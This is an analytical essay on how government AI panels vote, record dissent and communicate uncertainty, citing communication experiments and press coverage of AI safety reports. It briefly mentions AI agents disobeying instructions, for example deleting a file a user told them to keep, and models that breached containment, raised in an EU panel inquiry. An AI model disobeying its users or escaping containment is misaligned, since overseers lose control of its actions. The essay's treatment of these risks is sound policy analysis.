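
A report should print each dissent beside the sentence it disputes, in every version, including the public one and the one-page summary. It should also say who the dissenters are and what they know about the subject. The public would have learned much more from "the department's centrifuge specialists disagree" than from "some". Even a well-placed dissent may not change a decision. Congress had the nuclear dissent in the summary and still authorised the war, for several reasons besides the tubes. But Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, read both versions and voted against the war, and he later wrote that the differences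 between them had troubled him.

### How the EU panel votes

Of the four government AI panels, only the EU's has published rules under which members vote on whether a danger exists. They vote on "qualified alerts", which are formal warnings that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the law's criteria for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an alert lets the Commission demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes.

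The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets these thresholds:

| Decision | Members needed, out of 60 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a public hearing | 3 | The chair may pass the request to the secretariat |
| Ask for a company's documents | 20 (one third) | The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate |
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 (simple majority) | The AI Office acts on the alert or closes it |
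| Adopt rules of procedure | 31 (simple majority) | The secretariat must agree to them |
| Adopt an opinion | Left to the rules of procedure | The secretariat publishes it, unless that would reveal secrets |

An alert needs a majority of all members, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. The Commission justified this threshold by the consequences an alert could have for a company. Its 2024 draft had set a higher threshold, a qualified majority. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) called this "an unnecessarily high bar", since an alert does not by itself impose anything on a developer, and warned of deadlock. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it had an interest in making warnings easier to issue, but its argument is sound. A false alarm takes up some of the AI Office's time, because officials have to examine it before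 they act, but a danger may go unexamined if the alert falls a few votes short.

The one-third rule gives a minority unusual protection, because 20 members who suspect a problem can ask for evidence even if the other 40 see no need for it. But if the AI Office obtains the documents, only the rapporteur (the member in charge of the task) and the contributors, normally two, may read them. The other members could therefore vote on an alert without seeing the evidence that led to it.

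The regulation contains no clause on minority views. An alert must include reasons, but it doesn't have to include the number of votes or the arguments of those who voted against it. If 30 members think a model is dangerous and 30 don't, the panel sends no alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to record the tie. The secretariat doesn't have to publish alerts either. The Future of Life Institute had asked for alerts to be published without the names of models and companies, and for a public summary of how the AI Office responded, but the final text requires neither. Members must also keep confidential information to themselves, so an outvoted member may be unable to give her important reasons in public.

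The procedure for opinions, which cover matters such as how to test or classify models, is even less settled. During the consultation, the association of Europe's actuaries (AAE, 2024) asked whether the panel could issue an opinion without review by the AI Office. The final regulation lets members start work on their own initiative and mentions no such review. But the AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly provide the secretariat, which must agree to the rules of procedure.

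Those rules may allow a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless members object by a deadline. This saves time on routine matters, but it counts people who were busy or unsure as supporters. The European Commission's earlier expert group on AI could also adopt opinions in writing. Under its rules, a simple majority of members could stop the written procedure and ask for a meeting, so a minority could not insist on a discussion.

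The EU panel could fix much of this without a new law. Under the Commission's standard rules for expert groups, members who vote against an opinion or abstain already have the right to attach a summary of their reasons. The panel could adopt the same rule for its opinions and alerts, and add the vote count.

The procedure for alerts seems untested. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, including one about every time a model had breached containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes these questions and the panel's session on 23 November, but mentions no alert, vote or dissent.

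### Footnotes for governments

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, proposed a different use of dissent while the UN was negotiating its AI panel. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended two main bodies. A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write an annual report, and a council of 40 governments, elected by the General Assembly, would review it.

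The council would try to approve the report by consensus. If that failed, a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40, would be enough, and the council would need the same majority to change the experts' wording. Any government on the council could record its dissent in a footnote, much as a country can sign a treaty with a reservation about one paragraph. Separate advisory councils for industry and civil society could also add footnotes, but only if all their members agreed.

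Morse and colleagues argue that an annual report cannot wait for the consensus that the climate panel requires. Their procedure would prevent any one government from holding up the text, while letting it object publicly. Governments that had approved a report would also be more likely to publicise and use it.

The proposal's weak point is that governments can amend the report. Twenty-seven of them could delete a warning about loss of control even if every scientist on the committee wanted to keep it. When governments revise a climate summary, its authors can object that the new wording contradicts the chapters, but Morse and colleagues give their experts no comparable veto. Fourteen governments could also withhold approval, and Morse and colleagues don't explain what would then happen to the report.

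Under the proposal, only governments would have a right to dissent. The experts would write by consensus and follow a norm of including "all credible positions", so a scientist who thought the report understated the danger would have to persuade her colleagues that her position was credible. The proposal would be better if experts could sign footnotes too, because readers could then tell scientific objections from diplomatic ones.

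The UN did not create such a council, so the report has no place where a government that rejects a finding must say which sentence it rejects and why.

### The choice of voters

When a panel decides by vote, whoever appoints its members can influence the result. If a panel favored an alert by 31 to 29, replacing one supporter with an opponent would be enough to stop it. The Commission appoints the EU panel under national quotas. Governments pressed for these quotas when the Commission needed their approval, according to Zenner (2025) in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubts that every small country has an expert on the most advanced AI. The selection criteria cover expertise, independence, nationality and gender, but not candidates' views on the size of the risk.

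The European Commission's list of members includes Bengio and several people from organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the founding executive director of a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. These members are well qualified, and a panel on systemic risk needs people who have studied it. But a sceptic could fairly say that a majority of such a panel doesn't represent a majority of AI researchers.

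The same bias would affect a consensus report, where it would be harder to see. When a panel publishes names and votes, outsiders can at least compare each vote with the member's earlier statements. A vote is most informative when it goes against the member's known views, for example if Bengio voted against an alert or a prominent sceptic voted for one.

### Lobbying

Companies and campaigners can use published votes to decide which members to pressure. Whether this makes voting worse than consensus depends on how many votes an alert needs and how many members support it. If every member has to agree, a company needs to persuade only one to weaken a warning. If 31 votes are enough and 40 members support an alert, the company has to persuade ten. A panel split almost evenly is much more vulnerable, because one or two members can decide the result.

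Too much publicity can also discourage dissent. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings on interest rates after a delay. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. A panel can reduce this effect by publishing votes and written reasons while keeping the discussion private. It could also withhold names for a few years if members depend on AI companies for research money, though readers could not check for conflicts of interest until the names were released.

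### When the count contradicts itself

The most serious objection to voting is that a yes or no can't express a complex judgement. If 31 members are 55% sure of a danger and 29 are 45% sure, they almost agree, but their vote looks the same as one between two camps that are certain of opposite answers.

Votes on connected questions can even produce a contradiction. Suppose that three experts agree that AI is a serious danger only if future systems are able to escape control and also have goals that conflict with people's:

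| | Able to escape? | Conflicting goals? | Serious danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a panel can accept two conditions and still reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when each expert is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method can always avoid this if it settles each question separately and treats all members and all questions alike. The problem applies to AI panels because severe loss of control depends on several conditions at once. A chair could steer a panel toward an alarming result by asking for votes on the conditions, or toward a reassuring one by asking only about the conclusion.

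A panel can deal with this by voting on every part and publishing each member's full set of answers. In the example, a minister would learn that B and C both reject the conclusion, but that B doubts the systems' goals and C doubts their abilities, so different evidence would reassure or alarm each of them. The vote count also guards against false balance, since readers can see when only two of 60 members have signed a dissent. A panel that cannot publish this much could at least follow the FDA's example and have every member explain their vote.

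## What experiments show about readers of agreed and divided advice

People who want a panel to publish one agreed text often assume that readers lose trust in experts who disagree openly, while those who prefer ranges, vote counts or dissents assume that readers can cope with disagreement. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have tested parts of both assumptions, mostly with texts about climate change, health and official statistics. In a typical experiment, they show different versions of a text to randomly assigned groups and compare the groups' answers.

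Researchers often express the difference between two groups as *d*, the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary within a group. If *d* is 0.5, the average person who read the message scored higher than about 69% of those who didn't. If *d* is 0.1, that figure falls to about 54%, where 50% would mean no effect.

### Telling people that scientists agree

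One of the messages researchers have tested most is a single sentence stating that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. They expect people who learn that more scientists agree than they had thought to become more convinced and more worried, and then more willing to support public action. *The Gateway Belief Model*, named after this theory, reports a test in which the answers of 6,301 Americans fitted it.

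Most such experiments took place in the United States, but Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested the message on 10,527 people on six continents in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. About a third of them read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Another third read this and also that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The rest read an unrelated control message. Beforehand, participants had guessed on average that about 85% of climate scientists agreed on human-caused change, 12 points too low.

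The 97% sentence corrected much of this mistake (*d* = 0.47). It changed people's own beliefs much less, with an effect of 0.06 on the belief that the climate is changing and 0.10 on the belief that people are the main cause. Worry rose by 0.05. Support for public action rose by 0.02, too little to distinguish from no effect, and adding the sentence about a crisis did not increase that support. Većkalov and colleagues cite two analyses that pooled earlier experiments and found a similar pattern, with an effect of 0.56 on perceived agreement but only about 0.1 on beliefs and worry.

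The results make sense if the change at each stage produces a smaller change at the next. Belief in human causation moved about a fifth as much as perceived agreement. If support for action then moved a fifth as much as belief, it would rise by about 0.02, which is what the experiment measured. An effect of that size may be real, but it is too small for a politician to notice in an opinion poll. Participants also read the message only once, and people's support for a policy depends on what it costs them as well as on what scientists think. Landrum and Slater, in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, note that researchers still argue, sometimes fiercely, about how to test such messages.

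Estimates of scientific agreement rose most among people who had not heard the message before, distrusted climate scientists or leaned to the political right. They had started with lower estimates, so they had more to correct. This counts against the common fear that a statement of consensus only influences people who already believe it.

For a statement of consensus to have this effect, experts must agree and the public must underestimate how far they do. An AI panel could meet the first condition on narrow points, such as the lack of any reliable way to guarantee that AI agents follow instructions, but not on the probability of losing control, where agreement would be much lower than 97%. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some participants read that 97% of scientists agreed about either climate change or the safety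 of genetically modified food, and others read that 63% did. As the title indicates, people's beliefs followed the level of agreement they perceived. A panel that announced a narrow majority could therefore weaken a belief among readers who had assumed a large majority.

### Telling them that scientists disagree

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how much scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Reading about even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who had read nothing about the scientific debate, and Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that the public assumes nearly all scientists agree unless told otherwise.

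Defenders of the single text can use this result, because it suggests that a panel with one dissenter in ten would lose support by mentioning him. But according to Gustafson and Rice's *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), the average combines two opposite reactions. Among people who trusted scientists, support rose as agreement increased from 60% to 80% and 98%. Among people who distrusted them, support fell, perhaps because near-unanimity looked like collusion. In the 27-country test, distrustful people did accept that scientists agreed, but that does not mean they would support a policy because of it.

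AI panels may also lose less by reporting disagreement, because many of their readers already know that Hinton and LeCun disagree and so don't start by assuming that experts nearly all agree.

Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments from 48 publications, with 38,947 participants. They separated texts in which scientists or studies contradicted one another from texts that gave a range or a probability, such as "7–15 cm" or "a 65% chance". They counted a result as negative if readers believed the message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. Seventeen of the publications contained negative results from showing disagreement, and none contained a positive one. Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none.

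A later analysis combining the results of 43 articles found no such contrast (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*). Showing disagreement changed attitudes by −0.12, and giving ranges or other technical uncertainty changed them by −0.15. Neither affected credibility. The difference from Gustafson and Rice's findings may be partly due to method. They sorted results into positive, negative and null, and a small experiment can easily miss a slight effect that averaging many experiments can reveal. It is therefore uncertain whether disagreement does more harm than a range, but the average effect of either is small.

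The effect of showing that scientists disagree also depends on the subject. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested this with 2,247 Americans on the topics of climate change, food labels and dangerous machinery. Showing disagreement had some negative effects for climate change but none for the other two topics.

If the evidence for a danger is poor and readers become less sure of the danger after learning this, the report has informed them correctly. Their weaker attitude would be a failure only for a panel that wanted to persuade them.

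### Two ways to say "1% to 20%"

Suppose a minister asks two experts how likely a disaster is. They might both say that the chance is somewhere between 1% and 20% and that nobody can be more exact, or one might say 1% and the other 20%. Both cases span the same range, but in the second the minister has to wonder which expert is wrong, and whether one of them is incompetent or has an ulterior motive.

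Gustafson and Rice cite research by the psychologist Michael Smithson in which people preferred ambiguity to conflict. They suggest two further reasons why disagreement among experts might do more harm than a range around a central estimate. Readers seem to form a rough average of what experts think, so each dissenter pulls the average down. A dissenter also gives readers direct evidence against the claim, which a range does not.

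A divided panel could therefore lose less trust if all its members signed a statement such as "our estimates run from 1% to 20%, and we agree that present evidence cannot narrow that range." But it should do this only if the statement is true. A member who thinks the evidence clearly supports 1% does not agree that the range cannot be narrowed, and the joint statement would hide her objection.

Readers can also use a disagreement to confirm what they already think. In an experiment by Nan and Daily that Gustafson and Rice describe, people read that scientists disagreed about the safety of vaccines. Those who had supported vaccines became more supportive, and those who had opposed them became less supportive. This result supports the old argument that a minister who receives several opinions will choose the one he likes.

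Stating the weight of evidence may reduce the problem. In another experiment in the review, by Clarke and colleagues, readers of an article about the supposed link between vaccines and autism saw a caveat along with a description of where most of the evidence lay. They then thought scientists were more certain and less divided. This is a reason for panels to state how many members hold each view, at least when the split is lopsided, though doing so would make the disagreement more obvious when a panel is evenly split.

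### A range or a vague warning

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues at Cambridge tested whether people trust a number less when they are told it is uncertain. In the first of five experiments, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version gave British unemployment as 1,484,000. A second added a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third added only that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

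The researchers combined the results of this experiment with those of three similar ones, for a total of 4,249 participants across all four. The table gives each effect as *d*, compared with people who read only the number.

| Effect on readers | Central figure with a range | Sentence saying the figure is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain they thought the number was | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
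| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers trusted the number slightly less when it came with a range, but their trust in its producers barely changed. The vague sentence reduced trust more, perhaps because a range shows that someone has measured the uncertainty. In the experiment on migration, a divisive subject in Britain, people who disliked immigration trusted the statistics less than others did but reacted to the range in the same way.

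The fifth experiment tested 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others read that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The second group thought the figure was a little less certain but trusted it, and the statisticians behind it, just as much.

Other studies found similar results for trust in the source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 figures and found that giving a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies, 23 of which had individually found no effect on trust in the source, and found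 no overall effect.

An average effect near zero can hide strong reactions in opposite directions. In studies of environmental health risks reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Prior beliefs may explain some of this difference, as Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. People have reason to resent a caveat if the evidence supports their opinion, but may welcome one if it contradicts their opinion.

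In one of the Cambridge experiments, people who read that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000" trusted the figure less than people who read only a single number (*d* of about 0.35), but adding the same range after a central figure did not measurably reduce trust. A panel that lists its members' estimates from 0.01% to 50% and refuses to average them may lose some trust in the same way. It may still be right to refuse, because the choice of average could mislead a minister, and that could do more harm than a slight loss of trust.

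In another experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range hardly changed how uncertain readers thought the number was. Readers of an AI report might likewise fail to see how much wider a 5,000-fold range is than a twofold one, so the panel should explain the difference in words. The Cambridge results may not carry over fully, because they concern facts that someone could in principle count, like the number of unemployed people, and nobody can count the probability of a future disaster.

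Admitting uncertainty early can also protect trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which people read either a confident or a more tentative statement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. When they later learned that the vaccines worked less well than stated, trust in the government representative generally fell, but it fell less among those who had read the tentative statement. AI panels have more reason than most panels to consider this, because a new model can overturn their statements about current systems within months.

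### What readers take "very likely" to mean

The climate panel gives each of its probability words a defined range, but most people don't know the definitions. For their 2014 paper, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries, speaking 17 languages, what the panel's sentences meant. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. Most participants thought it meant around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu worked. Dialogue Earth reported that he had found similar misreadings among 223 American volunteers a few years earlier.

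The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for its own scientists, reports that people take terms for high probabilities to mean lower ones than the writer intended, and terms for low probabilities to mean higher ones. Some people even put the terms in the wrong order. If one AI expert wrote that a catastrophe was "very unlikely" and another that it was "very likely", readers would therefore tend to think the two views were closer than they are.

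Printing a table of definitions helps only slightly, because readers have to look up each word. Putting the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", works much better. In Budescu's international study, this doubled the share of participants who understood sentences with the most extreme terms as the panel intended. It also led speakers of different languages to interpret the words more similarly.

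Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, found the same with the vocabulary of American intelligence agencies. In their online test of 924 people, 66% of interpretations matched the official meaning when the numbers appeared in brackets after each term, compared with 32% without numbers. Neither a table that readers could open with a click nor a note that appeared when they pointed at the word improved the results substantially.

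Budescu (2016) proposed the bracketed format to the climate panel at a meeting in Oslo. He also suggested that authors narrow the range where their data allow it, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)". The panel's 2021 summary still kept the definitions in a footnote.

Specialists don't agree on what "likely" means either. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports what 19 professional forecasters meant when they called an avalanche likely. Ten of them meant a chance of 50% or less, and one meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The researchers suggest that some forecasters consider even a 10% chance high for an avalanche. An AI researcher who calls loss of control "likely" may also have a low probability in mind. The 2025 International AI Safety Report stated that some experts thought loss of control likely, but it gave no number that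 would rule this out.

### How officials read evidence

Ministers and their advisers matter more to a panel than the general public does, but few researchers have managed to recruit them. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) did so at the 2015 Paris climate conference for *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*. They asked 217 policymakers, more than half of them negotiators, how much they expected the planet to warm by 2100, then showed them a summary of climate model predictions and asked again.

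The policymakers gave the climate models' forecasts less weight than their own earlier opinions. They moved further towards the forecasts when they saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range. European business students who took the same test moved further than the policymakers, and the format made no difference to them. The result is encouraging for a panel that wants to print every member's estimate, but it also shows that officials may not react as students do. However, climate models share the same physics and disagree much less than AI experts do, so a list of AI estimates might make it easier for officials to keep their original opinions.

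For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied officials, aid workers and researchers at workshops of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They asked participants what effect they expected a development programme to have, showed them results from studies, and asked again. Participants changed their minds more when the results were better than expected than when the results were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

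If officials treat AI estimates in the same way, they will remember the middle of a range and forget its width. They may also give more weight to the reassuring estimates, although a low estimate of a danger is not quite the same as good news about a school programme. A panel could make the width harder to overlook by describing what a government should do at each end of the range, rather than giving only a pair of numbers.

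More evidence does not necessarily help politicians interpret it accurately. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on the performance of public and private service providers. The politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their views on privatisation. When given more evidence, they relied on their prior views even more, contrary to the researchers' expectations. A long chapter on the evidence for both sides of the AI dispute could have the same effect on a minister who has already chosen a side.

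Discussing a report with officials may work better than making it longer. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found in *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019) that staff of the World Bank and of Britain's aid ministry interpreted data less accurately when it concerned the minimum wage than when it concerned a skin cream. In another experiment, discussing problems with colleagues reduced some of their biases. A panel might therefore achieve more by presenting its findings to officials in a group, where someone can challenge a misreading, than by sending each official a copy of the report.

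Officials also seem to handle numerical probabilities sensibly. Intelligence analysts have long worried that a figure such as "30%" will make decision-makers overconfident. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Those who received probabilities as numbers instead of words were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. Numbers increased overconfidence only when the professionals made the estimates themselves, especially among the least accurate. This is a reason for an AI panel to check its members' forecasting records.

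These experiments all measured beliefs or hypothetical choices, but *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports what governments did in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The researchers told a random selection of mayors about research showing that reminder letters encourage people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. So evidence can change policy, at least when it is clear, undisputed and cheap to act on. A warning that AI might escape human control meets none of these conditions.

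### From climate and vaccines to AI

Very few researchers seem to have run comparable experiments on AI risk, and none appears to have varied how much experts agreed about it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested warnings by showing headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms such as bias and disinformation.

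*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also measures how people change their minds. It reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, who were asked before and after the talk how large the risk was, how high a priority governments should give it and how confident they were in their answers. But everyone had chosen to come and heard the same talk, so the answers cannot show how people would react to a divided panel. Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how arguments about AI safety affected the views of experts, who are not the readers a government panel writes for.

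Results from other fields are an imperfect substitute. Scientists agree that people are warming the planet and that vaccines don't cause autism. In experiments on those subjects, a text that emphasised disagreement often misled its readers, so researchers could reasonably count a loss of belief as harm. But AI experts are divided over loss of control, so a reader who becomes less certain after learning this understands the situation better.

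The participants were mostly members of the public who read a short text once. In the 27-country test, 68% had a university degree, so they didn't fully represent even the public. Dries, Schneider and their co-authors point out that most studies of trust used invented situations with no real organisation behind the message. A minister usually knows the panel's chair, has advisers who can explain a range, and hears from companies and campaigners who want her to interpret it their way.

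Few researchers have measured decisions. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes randomised trials in Norway and the United States in which people read about evidence that wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. When the text included the uncertainty, they said they were less likely to wear glasses during a surge in cases. A stated intention is closer to a decision than a trust score is, but it is not a decision, and this one involved only a cheap item.

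An AI panel could run a better test on its own readers before it publishes. It could write the same findings on loss of control in several forms, such as an agreed text, a description of the dispute, and a list of members' estimates. Officials from different ministries would each be assigned one form to read, then divide a fixed budget between research, safety rules and unrelated needs, and estimate how far the experts disagree. The budgets would show whether the report's form changed what officials would do, and the estimates would show whether they had understood the report.

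## What governments and the press took from the AI reports

No AI panel appears to have tested its report on officials in this way. The nearest substitute is to compare sentences from existing reports with later headlines, speeches and laws to see what people repeated, changed or ignored.

### "May", "cannot guarantee" and "do not wait"

In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel's example was novices misusing AI for fraud, hacking or biotechnology, which doesn't require an AI system to disobey anyone. The panel separately wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions.

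Yoshua Bengio combined the two points in his launch statement on 1 July 2026, and Reuters attributed the combined version to the whole panel in *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew a different lesson in his prepared remarks, published as the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

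| | On catastrophe | On guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's executive summary | The gap in risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | None that AI agents will obey instructions |
| Bengio's statement | AI could cause catastrophic harm on its own or through malicious users | Science cannot guarantee that it won't |
| Reuters | Unchecked AI "may pose catastrophic risks" | None that AI won't cause catastrophic harm |
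| Guterres | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; governments should "not wait", because without shared rules they will have less say |

The change in what nobody can guarantee matters, because an agent can disobey an instruction, for example by deleting a file its user told it to keep, without causing a catastrophe. Even a sceptic could accept Bengio's version, but many readers will take it to mean that the danger is large. The panel had published no probability that journalists could quote to give a sense of scale.

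The Reuters headline was fairly careful, since it kept the word "may". "Unchecked" also comes from the executive summary, but the members used it there in a milder claim, that rapid, unchecked deployment presents "considerable risks".

News coverage left out several qualifications. The members wrote that agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks if the present rate of improvement continued. *‘The science is here’*, from the UN's own news service, UN News, omitted that condition. Neither UN News nor Reuters mentioned that members did not have to endorse every point, or that Bengio said at the press conference that some researchers believe progress has reached a plateau.

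Other editors emphasized different parts of the same report. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* led with the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. UN India's explainer, *AI explained*, is subtitled "Why the world needs to act now", although the panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy.

When Guterres said "Do not wait," he made only half of the panel's argument, the warning against delay. Maria Ressa had told reporters at the launch that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without any, according to the United Nations transcript. Five days later, Ressa herself asked ministers not to wait for certainty that would come too late to matter.

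### What Geneva did with the report

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Kawamori (2026) wrote in the UN News article *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* that the meeting's central question was whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm.

The warning about control had already become less prominent by the opening session. At the launch, Ressa had given reporters three headlines: the pace of AI is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. Guterres gave the delegates in Geneva three warnings from the science, about speed, power and truth, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. His third warning was about AI-generated lies instead of control, though under "speed" he said that institutions were not ready for "machines that decide".

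The panel's members contributed to the change. Ressa illustrated the risks with a medical mistranslation, a 27-year-old software flaw that AI had found, and the death of a 14-year-old boy who had confided in a chatbot. Balaraman Ravindran, who presented the findings on security, mentioned loss of control once, in a list that also included bias and flattery.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw views converging in four areas: AI's promise for development, unequal access to computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. The abstract of their summary in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* does not mention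 catastrophic risk or loss of control.

The report's wording may have had little effect on what governments took from it. Six months of consultations preceded the meeting and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. So governments had stated their priorities before the panel published anything, and they found plenty in its report to support them. Most governments have no advanced AI company to regulate, but they have hospitals and schools that could use the technology.

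Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion among policy specialists on 23 July. Several thought the panel had extended the UN's conversation from capacity to safety and security. Others found the Geneva debate abstract and saw no clear path forward. The dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting, in May 2027.

The European Union made the most direct use of the panel. Roberto Viola, the Commission official who spoke for the EU, said that governments were making or avoiding major decisions on the basis of projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. He wanted the panel to provide a factual baseline (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). His examples of risk included harm to children, attacks on power grids and unpaid use of artists' work, but not loss of control.

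Viola added that "only" rigorous, peer-reviewed and internationally validated evidence is a solid basis for policy. That standard is hard to reconcile with the evidence dilemma, because a government that applied it strictly to loss of control would have to wait, perhaps for many years, before acting. The EU itself has not waited, since the AI Act already makes companies assess that risk.

### "Loss of control" in the headlines

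The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 did describe the experts' disagreement, so its press coverage is a useful comparison. A week later, as the Paris summit began, Free Malaysia Today ran a story by the news agency AFP under the headline *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. The article attributes the fear of losing control to Bengio, speaking at the presentation, and quotes his worry that "humanity could disappear within 10 years".

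That story left out the report's account of the dispute and presented the chair's opinions instead. It did not mention that some experts in the report considered loss of control implausible, or that the report described a broad consensus that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. According to the caption, the report "pushed for tighter regulations", but the report made no policy recommendations. Bengio, its chair, had called for regulation.

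A reporter with an hour to write will use the clearest sentence a prominent person says aloud, and "some experts consider it implausible, others likely" doesn't give an editor a headline. A panel could make its members' disagreement easier to report by describing it in the press release and having members from both sides answer questions together.

The report got a cool reception at the Paris summit in February 2025. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. British officials complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Neither government mentioned the experts' disagreements.

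A year later the United States declined to back the second edition. Bengio confirmed this and said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts. They have not said publicly whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from another international project, but the timing suggests withdrawal. The Biden administration had supported the first edition, and American support ended under Donald Trump even though the new executive summary was less alarming about loss of control than the old one.

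At the New Delhi summit that month, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. He argued that bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back adoption.

The report's risk categories have had more influence than its account of the dispute. Bengio's team sorted risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects. According to Tanner and colleagues, specialists at the July discussion noted that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law and guide further work on tracking risks. Officials can adopt the categories without deciding who is right about the size of each risk.

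### The American vote against the UN panel

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should not dictate AI governance and should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also objected to attempts to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

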